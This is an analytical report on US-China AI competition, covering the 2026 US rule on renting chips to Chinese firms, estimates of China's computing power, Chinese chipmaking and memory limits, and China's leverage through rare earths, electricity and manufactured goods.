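The rule controls the chips that provide computing power, but does not directly ban the sale of computing power to Chinese companies. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or moves or transfers it abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000.

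The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the 12,000,000 threshold equals roughly 760 chips, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 333 of them reach it. A cluster of that size is tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but it can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At that rate, 760 H100s would need about five months. The rule will therefore stop Chinese firms from renting frontier-scale clusters without a licence, but it leaves room for smaller developers and for experiments.

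Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres count as one if a network lets them share work and copy data as a single system. A licence requirement can also arise after the original sale if a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers. The rule still applies when the American chips are built into a foreign-made product, however small their share of its value. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, software that chooses which videos or products to show people.

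BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because it considers the risk of diversion high there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones like Megaspeed, and may put local companies that had nothing to do with China out of business.

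The rule also tightens checks on foundries by leaving them fewer ways to show that a chip is not a controlled AI processor, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. This mainly targets Chinese designers who have their chips made abroad. BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the provision that applies the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips anywhere in the world.

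The new rule leaves some gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule does not seem to cover these, because it applies to exports and transfers in other countries. A Chinese company could also spread its work across unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit, though this would make it hard to train a large model. The rule may also face legal challenges. BIS's claims about whether some past rentals were lawful are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster, and the agency's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 would help companies dispute them.

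The first effects came quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the affected trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. How much computing power China loses in the long run will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants.

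### How much computing power China has

Nobody knows exactly how much computing power Chinese companies can use, because smugglers hide their trade and cloud companies don't publish their customer lists. But the available estimates are reasonably consistent with each other.

| Source of Chinese firms' computing power | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, end of 2025 | about 1.2 million | Epoch AI |
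| Smuggled chips, end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Rented abroad, 2026 | about 1 million | ServerNews |

The first figure follows from Epoch AI's statement that the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases come to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made. The renting figure comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story that also projected a rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The renting figure is the weakest of the three. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a range of 670,000 to 9 million, and the top of that range is an outer limit rather than a likely value.

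Together the three come to almost 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how much computing power China's AI industry needs for its work, and arrives at about 2.8 million. A colleague of the analyst who made that estimate counted supply and reached nearly the same number, and the two did not compare results until they had finished. The analyst admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

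The compute gap is the ratio of the computing power available to American firms to that available to Chinese firms. Chipmakers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of that computing power is in the United States, which would put the American total at a little over 14 million. That is about 5 times what Chinese firms can use from all three sources, and about 12 times what they could use without smuggled and rented chips. By this rough calculation, Chinese firms get more than half of their computing power through smuggling and renting, which the controls have failed to stop. Grunewald's estimate is slightly lower, at almost half.

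### Where the gap could go

Rhodium Group has projected the gap in computing power to 2030 under two American policies. It measures the gap as the ratio of all the computing power installed in the United States to all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then falls. In the second, Washington strictly enforces the limits on renting, stops the smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The ratio doubles in 2027, from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the illegal and unregulated routes, so neither projects the gap if enforcement stays weak.

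By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many AI chips China can make for itself.

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement more than triples the gap if Chinese output grows slowly, but makes much less difference if it grows quickly. Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls would speed up China's own chipmaking. If they sped it up enough to move China from slow to fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger advantage for only a few years. That could still matter a great deal to people who expect the next few years to be decisive.

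The jump in 2027 is more predictable than the figures for 2030, because American rules can cut off rented chips within months, while smuggled chips keep working for years after the smuggling stops. The transactional policy would let Chinese firms keep renting chips but move the business to companies that Washington can supervise. Its supporters hope the United States could then use China's dependence as leverage by threatening to withdraw access. The threat would be weaker if Chinese firms built up a domestic supply in the meantime, as Beijing wants.

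Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the administration from committing to either. Policy in 2026 has so far fit that description. In January the government made it easier to sell the H200 to China, and in November it made it much harder for Chinese firms to rent the same chip in Malaysia.

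## Can China make the advanced chips it cannot buy?

China makes AI chips that run today's models well, but it makes far too few of them, and each is much weaker than Nvidia's best. The main limits are in manufacturing rather than design, because Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines and have only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). How many chips they can make also matters for American policy, because Rhodium Group's projections of the compute gap in 2030 depend heavily on it.

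### Design and software

Huawei and Cambricon are the leading Chinese designers of AI chips, and internet companies such as Alibaba also design their own. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than design.

Software has been a bigger problem. Programmers have spent years writing AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another chip takes work. DeepSeek has released tools that let developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). An open-source project also supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several types of Ascend system, as Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

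Running a trained model, known as inference, is easier to move to new chips than training, which keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic ones for inference, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). However, Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that DeepSeek did not train its V4 model on Nvidia hardware. Even if he is right, analysts cited in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) say that training in China still often relies on American chips.

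### Printing circuits without EUV

SMIC, China's best foundry, prints circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a simple formula:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The value of k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, so their limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its limit is about 10 nanometres.

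Chipmakers can get past the DUV limit with multiple patterning, which builds up one fine pattern in several rounds. In one version, the factory prints and etches every second line, then shifts the pattern slightly and adds the lines in between. In another, it prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the lines. A thin wall of film remains on each side of where a line stood, which halves the spacing, and the factory can repeat the process to halve it again.

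The extra rounds lower both output and yield, the share of chips that work. Each wafer spends longer in the printing, coating and etching machines, so a factory with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers a month. Each round is also another chance for dust or a misalignment of a few nanometres to ruin a chip. Suppose a chip has 20 very fine layers, and each layer needs one round with EUV or four with DUV. If each round ruins 0.5% of the chips that still work, about 90% work after the 20 EUV rounds but only about 67% after the 80 DUV rounds.

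Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects occur at random with density D, the probability that a chip of area A has none is e^(−AD). At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of chips measuring one square centimetre would work, but only 30% of those measuring six. Huawei reduces these losses by splitting the processor of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, across two smaller pieces of silicon.

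SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Its latest process fits more transistors into the same area than the previous one, but *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Huawei phone processor made with it is still much less efficient than those of foreign rivals.

Fifteen Chinese designers are competing for SMIC's advanced production lines. Huawei has secured 43% of this capacity for 2026 and Cambricon 11%, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. Even Huawei has to choose between phone chips and AI chips. Its executive Yu Chengdong has admitted that China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both. SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that figure includes older types of chip, so it is a poor guide to how many AI chips the company can make.

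China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. In October 2026 Huxiu still described Chinese EUV equipment as under development. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. His admission carries some weight because the state-run newspaper usually emphasises Chinese progress. China is stronger in the tools that deposit and etch thin films. NAURA makes these tools, and multiple patterning uses them heavily.

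### Memory and packaging

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical wires, may now limit Chinese output as much as SMIC does. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, has begun to make small quantities of HBM3E. Nvidia uses the same generation of memory in the H200.

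Only a little over 20% of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable, according to a Reuters report summarised in ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gives a range of 20% to 30%. CXMT is willing to start production anyway, which shows how scarce this memory is in China. Yields could rise quickly, because small improvements in each layer's success rate compound across the stack. If a quarter of eight-layer stacks work, for example, each layer succeeds about 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% would make about two-thirds of the stacks usable.

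A worldwide memory shortage has given CXMT more money to expand into HBM, according to *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026). But the shortage also makes ordinary memory very profitable, so CXMT gives up more income for each wafer it uses on HBM.

Huawei says it designed the memory in its Ascend 950 chips itself, but it has not said who makes it. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei may have an unnamed Chinese supplier, or it may still depend on foreign parts. The difference matters because a domestic production line can grow, while a stockpile of foreign parts runs out. *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the two companies will present memory research at one of the main international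 chip conferences in February 2027. Conference papers show technical skill but not the ability to manufacture at scale.

The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Tao reports that a Chinese company has developed this kind of packaging for high-performance computing. There is less public evidence about output or yield, but Chinese executives complain about packaging much less than about factories and memory.

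### Huawei's newest chip against Nvidia's

Huawei's best chip on the market is the Ascend 950DT. It does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H200 and less than a quarter as many as the B200. Its memory is much closer to the H200's, with 144 gigabytes against 141 and a speed of 4 terabytes a second against 4.8.

Memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate answers. This helps explain why Jensen Huang compared the Ascend 950 to the H200, as Amir (2026) reports in *Huawei is now renting out its most advanced GPU clusters*. The comparison is fair for many inference tasks but overstates the Ascend 950's performance in training, which depends more on raw computing power.

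The Chinese developer MiniMax says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens a second on each Huawei Ascend 950DT chip, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's much more powerful GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But the comparison is between different models as well as different chips, and MiniMax built M4 to move some of its working data out of scarce HBM and onto ordinary storage drives. The result shows that good software can make up for weak hardware in some tasks, but it doesn't show that the two chips are equal.

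Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is much further ahead of Huawei's Ascend chips. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) presents Huawei's Atlas 950, a system that connects 8,192 Ascends. By Huawei's own figures, which Convequity reproduces in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, it has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, a Rubin system planned for the second half of 2026. The NVL144 contains only 72 chips, each made of two processors, so one Rubin chip does about as much as 17 Ascends. Huawei can build a more powerful system by connecting far more chips, but this uses more of SMIC's limited capacity and China's scarce memory.

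### How many chips China makes

Chinese companies supplied about 1.6 million of the 4 million AI chips shipped to their home market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei supplied 812,000 and Alibaba's chip division 265,000. The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese AI chips grew at that rate, they would reach about 3 million.

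Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei alone will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. If other Chinese companies' chips were as powerful as Huawei's, the whole industry's output would equal about 1.8 million H100s. Chinese production in 2026 would therefore be between 4% and 8% of Nvidia's, though the top of that range is probably too high because Huawei's are among the strongest Chinese chips.

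Demand far exceeds supply. Huawei had sold out of its older Ascend 910C by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, more than a tenth of Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's output in 2026. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, while Huxiu cites a Reuters report of 20% to 50% increases over two months, mainly because of the cost of HBM.

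### A rising share of a constrained market

Estimates of Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market vary widely, even for the same year. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's AI server figures, which have a separate category for chips that internet companies design for themselves. The table adds those chips to the Chinese total.

| What the estimate measures | Chinese share in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Source |
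|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 41% | – | Tom's Hardware |
| AI servers | 66% | 79% | Deng |
| AI chips (TrendForce, August 2026) | – | 90% | Tom's Hardware |

All the estimates show the Chinese share rising fast, but a larger share can come without more computing power. If imports stopped and domestic production stayed the same, the Chinese share would rise to 100% while companies got far fewer chips. Something like this may be happening, because if Chinese companies make 3 million chips in 2026 and have 79% to 90% of the market, the whole market is only 3.3 to 3.8 million chips, fewer than in 2025. Total computing power may still have grown, since many of the Nvidia chips sold in China in 2025 were probably slow H20s. The figures also leave out most smuggled chips and all chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

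### Do export controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics argue that the controls backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers market share they could not have won from Nvidia in open competition. Chen says that domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market rose from less than 10% before the 2022 controls to nearly 50% three years later. He thinks the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" by showing Chinese firms that they had to build their own technology or lose. He also worries that Huawei and DeepSeek will develop a complete alternative to American AI technology in China and then export it to poorer countries.

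Guaranteed customers matter in an industry where firms improve quickly with experience. Export controls could give Huawei such customers, as the list of approved suppliers did for Chinese battery makers, without Beijing having to exclude any competitors. Nvidia warned investors in August that its difficulty selling to Chinese data centres was helping competitors attract customers and developers. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible, because a programmer who has adapted software to Huawei's Ascend chips has less reason to switch back.

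SMIC had record sales of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of them in China, and its profit more than doubled (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Much of the growth came from ordinary chips that the AI boom also requires, such as memory controllers, so export controls don't account for all of it.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was already pursuing self-reliance. Beijing set up its chip fund in 2014, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 made technological self-reliance a national priority. Beijing has also kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell, which raises the domestic share whatever the American rules are. Nvidia reported that it could not sell all the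 H200s it had permission to export, and the ones it did sell brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue that quarter.

The timing suggests that Beijing's restrictions explain only the later part of Nvidia's decline in China. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already fallen to 66% in 2024, before Beijing restricted the H20, according to Tom's Hardware. Bernstein estimated that the share fell to 40% in 2025 and expected it to reach 8% in 2026. American controls probably contributed to the early decline by forcing Nvidia to sell weaker chips, but Chinese policy could also have caused some of it.

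To separate these two causes, researchers could compare AI chips with products that Beijing also wants to make at home but Washington has not restricted, such as ordinary processors for office computers. If Chinese firms gained market share equally fast in both, self-reliance policy would be the better explanation. Researchers could also look at what happened just after each new American rule, as Jin and colleagues did for open AI software. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers copied the code of each language-model project 0.143 more times per week, while American developers copied it 0.012 more times. The researchers describe this as an association rather than proof of cause. Copying code is also much easier than ordering chips, so a similar study of chip orders and factory investment would be more informative.

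Observers quoted by Ma say that China's shift to domestic chips is now irreversible whether Washington tightens its rules or relaxes them. If so, tightening the controls further would create little extra urgency, even though past controls may well have backfired by spurring domestic growth. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so for now more demand mostly raises prices. Higher profits can pay for new factories later, but Chinese chipmakers still couldn't buy EUV machines.

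### Why the solar method has not worked for chips

Suntech could start with second-hand machines, but even a Chinese foundry with far more money cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines from anyone. ASML's machines depend on specialised suppliers of mirrors, lasers and other parts, so China has to recreate much of a supply chain rather than copy one product.

Chipmaking also relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Engineers raise yields by adjusting hundreds of steps that affect one another, and they learn which adjustments work by making chips in large numbers. Equipment makers pass on some of this experience when they install and maintain their machines, but American controls restrict this support as well as the machines. China can hire experienced engineers from abroad, as the EUV project seems to have done, but a few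 specialists cannot quickly replace thousands of people with years of practice on the same equipment.

The technology China has to catch up with is also improving much faster than it did in solar. Huawei plans to launch its next chip, the Ascend 960, in two versions in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It should do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a level that Nvidia reached with the H100 in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, should do about 4,000 trillion, slightly less than the B200, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024. Huawei aims to double computing power with each generation. If it keeps doing so once a year, it will match Nvidia's Rubin in about 2030, which would still leave it about four years behind.

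## What do minerals, electricity and factories give China in AI?

China is short of advanced chips, but American companies depend on it for metals, batteries and electrical parts. It also has far more electricity than the United States. Minerals have given Beijing the most bargaining power so far. Cheap electricity matters less than people often claim, because power is a small part of the cost of AI computing.

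### How China came to refine the metals

China's hold on rare earths is stronger in refining than in mining. It has about half of known reserves and mined about 69% of the world's output in 2025 (Johnston, 2026, *Rare Earths*), but it refines more than 90% (Global Rift, 2026, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*). Refiners have to separate elements that are chemically almost identical, which takes many stages and leaves toxic waste. Western companies developed the main methods decades ago (Camba, 2026, *The Burn and the Choke*), but cheap and reliable Chinese supplies gave them little reason to keep refining. Those low prices left out some of the damage in Inner Mongolia and southern China, where acid and dumped waste contaminated soil and water.

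Geology also helped China with heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Clays in southern China are rich in these elements and cheap to mine, a geologist told S&P Global.

Gallium is mostly a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so a country with a large aluminium industry can produce it cheaply. According to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped making primary gallium between 2013 and 2016, and the United States has made none since 1987. China now makes 99% of the world's primary gallium. It is also the largest producer of germanium, which comes mainly from zinc ores and coal.

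AI processors are mostly silicon, but the equipment around them uses these metals. Gallium is used in power electronics and optical parts, and germanium in the glass of optical fibres. Hard drives and cooling fans contain rare-earth magnets. Yttrium oxide, another rare-earth product, coats parts inside chipmaking machines, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026).

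The quantities of minerals involved are small. The IEA forecasts that by 2030 data centres will need gallium equal to 11% of world demand in 2024, and rare earths equal to 3%, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. The United States imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. But a factory may have to stop a very expensive machine if it runs out of a cheap coating.

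### The controls and the truce

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. The gallium ban did little damage. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, and the average price rose by about 30%. Germanium was harder to replace. Tolcin (2026) estimates in *Germanium* that American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds and that its average price in Europe roughly doubled.

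In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. Within weeks carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States 333 tons of yttrium in the eight months before the controls and 17 tons in the eight months after.

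On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which copied the American practice of regulating goods made in other countries. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* would have required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, coating materials and parts if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. Officials would have reviewed exports case by case if they were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for research on AI with potential military uses. This would have given Beijing a say over supplies to every advanced chip factory in the world.

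Before the main provisions took effect, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in South Korea. China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium and germanium. The United States suspended its affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies such as Huawei. China's April licensing system stayed in force, and Beijing gave general licences only to selected exporters, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) called China's promise of general licences a "de facto removal" of all the controls it had imposed since 2023.

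Trade therefore recovered unevenly. In November 2025 Chinese magnet shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11% lower. Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026) reported that by February 2026 two suppliers to American aerospace and chip companies were turning away some customers. According to Johnston's *Yttrium* (2026), the price of yttrium oxide in China rose by only 42% in 2025, which suggests that the shortage elsewhere was due more to a lack of export permits than to a lack of yttrium.

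The truce now depends on short suspensions of China's export controls. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension of the gallium and germanium ban runs to 27 January, but China still bans sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

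### Has the threat changed American chip policy?

The affiliates rule is the clearest case. China announced its October controls ten days after the rule took effect, and each government suspended its measure in exchange for the other doing the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the deadline for the American suspension to 10 January 2027, the same day as China's.

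The link to Nvidia's H20 chip is weaker. When Washington allowed sales to resume in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to The Japan Times. Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025) reported that he later said the United States had offered to lift the controls in return for easier access to magnets. But he gave few details, and the decision came days after Nvidia's chief executive met Trump. Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered as much as the magnets, and Lutnick had reason to present a concession to China as part of a bargain.

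Washington sometimes tightened chip controls to get minerals. In spring 2025 it stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. Lutnick said in a television interview reported by CNN that the American countermeasures that spring were a response to China "slow-rolling" its magnet deliveries. Washington imposed the software control as a bargaining tool and later withdrew it, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that minerals forced it to abandon a settled policy.

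CSIS concludes that China's rare-earth controls have "repeatedly restrained" American economic policy. That is fair for 2025 but does not fit November 2026 well. Six days after China extended the truce, Washington announced its rule against renting chips on a large scale to Chinese companies. Beijing could have responded by letting the gallium ban return, but it extended the suspension on 24 November. The threat of mineral controls has blocked at least one American rule and probably helped to loosen another, but it has not stopped Washington from tightening its chip controls.

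### How much does cheap electricity help?

China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its output rose by at least 250 terawatt-hours in 2024, enough to run 28 one-gigawatt data centres around the clock. American output had barely grown for most of the two decades before the AI boom, so utilities there had little recent experience of expanding the grid.

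China's AI chips need only a small part of this power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. If each needs two kilowatts, including cooling, together they would draw 3 gigawatts, or about 26 terawatt-hours a year. That is less than 0.3% of the electricity China generated in 2023. On the same assumption, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need almost 12 gigawatts, much of it in the United States.

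Xie (2026) argues in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so the winner will be whoever can run them most cheaply, and that electricity is the main cost. Xie estimates that Chinese solar power costs about two US cents per kilowatt-hour, but that transmitting it from the western deserts to the industrial east can easily double the cost.

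A rough calculation can test the claim. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $35 billion, with $25 billion going to chips and other computing hardware that last five years and $10 billion to buildings, cooling and electrical equipment that last fifteen. Running at full power all year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. An American operator might pay 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the average for American industry, and a Chinese operator 4 cents, which is Xie's figure including transmission.

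| Cost per year | Power at 8 cents | Power at 4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $5.00 billion | $5.00 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $0.67 billion | $0.67 billion |
| Electricity | $0.70 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Total | $6.37 billion | $6.02 billion |
| Electricity's share | 11% | 6% |

Halving the price of power lowers the total cost by less than 6%. The calculation leaves out interest, staff and repairs, which would make electricity's share smaller still. It also favours China, because it omits the batteries or other power stations a data centre needs at night, when solar panels produce nothing.

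Cheap power can offset some inefficiency in Chinese chips. If they use twice as much electricity for the same work, a price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour keeps the power bill level with that of an American site. But the Chinese site then needs twice the electrical and cooling capacity, which adds as much as $0.67 billion a year unless China builds more cheaply. Chip prices matter far more. If hardware costs 20% more for the same work, the extra $1 billion a year exceeds the American site's entire power bill. Xie's argument would apply if chips were cheap. If computing hardware cost 90% less, electricity would be the largest expense, at almost 38% of the total.

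For a data centre, getting power quickly matters more than getting it cheaply. Large American projects can wait several years for a grid connection. In this example, a finished data centre that stands idle for a year wastes about $5.7 billion, eight times its annual power bill. Some American developers therefore install gas turbines on site, even though the electricity often costs more than grid power. China is expanding its grid faster, which would be a great advantage if it had enough chips to use the power.

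### Batteries, transformers and other factory goods

China's dominance in manufacturing has spread well beyond the goods it is best known for. Boullenois and colleagues count 315 products in which China supplied more than half of world exports in 2024, up from 192 in 2021, a 64% rise that they describe as having "nearly doubled". The count doesn't measure how essential each product is or how easily another country could make it. It also leaves out Chinese parts inside goods from other countries, which Boullenois and colleagues consider a growing source of dependence.

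Batteries are probably American data centres' most serious dependence on China. Operators use them for backup power and to smooth sudden changes in demand, and most battery cells come from China. Beijing included some lithium-battery and graphite materials in its October 2025 export controls, so it evidently sees them as a source of leverage too.

Data centres need transformers to change the voltage of electricity from the grid. Manufacturers' order backlogs grew between 2020 and 2024, according to the IEA. Several other countries make transformers, so losing Chinese supplies would mainly mean longer waits. The delays could still be expensive, because a missing transformer can leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

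American companies depend least on China for the AI servers themselves. The servers' main chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, and manufacturers assemble many of the servers in Taiwan and Mexico. Servers still contain many small parts that may come from China, but this is hard to measure from trade statistics. For example, the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* notes that customs data on magnets leave out those inside finished goods.

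China can also use ordinary parts as leverage. When the Dutch government tried to take control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, Beijing blocked exports of the company's chips from China, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but resuming their supply became one of the terms of the truce between Trump and Xi.

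### Which chokepoint lasts longer?

Camba argues that China's leverage over rare earths will not last, because shortages and high prices bring money into new mines and refineries. Camba expects American leverage over chips to endure because each new generation of chips renews the American lead.

Japan's experience suggests that China's leverage can fade slowly. After a dispute with China in 2010, Japan began investing in other sources, including $250 million in the Australian company Lynas. Lynas did not produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide until May 2025, when its plant in Malaysia made it the first company outside China to do so. When China restricted exports to Japan in 2026, Japanese dysprosium imports fell to 13 tons in six months, about a fifth of their level two years earlier. Japan was still vulnerable to Chinese restrictions after 15 years of effort, although Camba presents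 it as a case of successful adaptation.

Other metals are easier to replace. American output of rare-earth compounds and metals, mostly the more common light ones, rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025, about a third of what the country used. Closed gallium plants outside China could make an estimated 100 tonnes a year if reopened, five times American consumption. But the United States has no fully commercial plant for refining yttrium.

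Replacing Chinese minerals is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. CSIS counts $7.3 billion in American government commitments to rare earths, about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend in four days. But China can resume exports and push prices below what a new producer needs. Washington has therefore guaranteed MP Materials, the main American producer, $110 a kilogram for ten years for a mixture of two light rare earths that sold for an average of $69 in 2025. Without such guarantees, a truce can discourage investment in new production, even if the threat of losing Chinese supplies had encouraged it.

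China has spent far more on chips, over $150 billion by 2024, and still cannot make the most advanced ones. But American leverage has weakened since Camba wrote. Camba relied on an estimate that smuggled chips made up 6% to 10% of China's AI computing power, while Epoch AI now puts them at about a third. Camba also expected sales of weaker Nvidia chips to keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, but Beijing has kept most of those chips out. Both the mineral controls and the chip controls encourage the targeted country to build its own supply. The chip controls should stay effective longer, because mineral refiners can use known chemistry, while Chinese chipmakers have to recreate machines that only one company can make.

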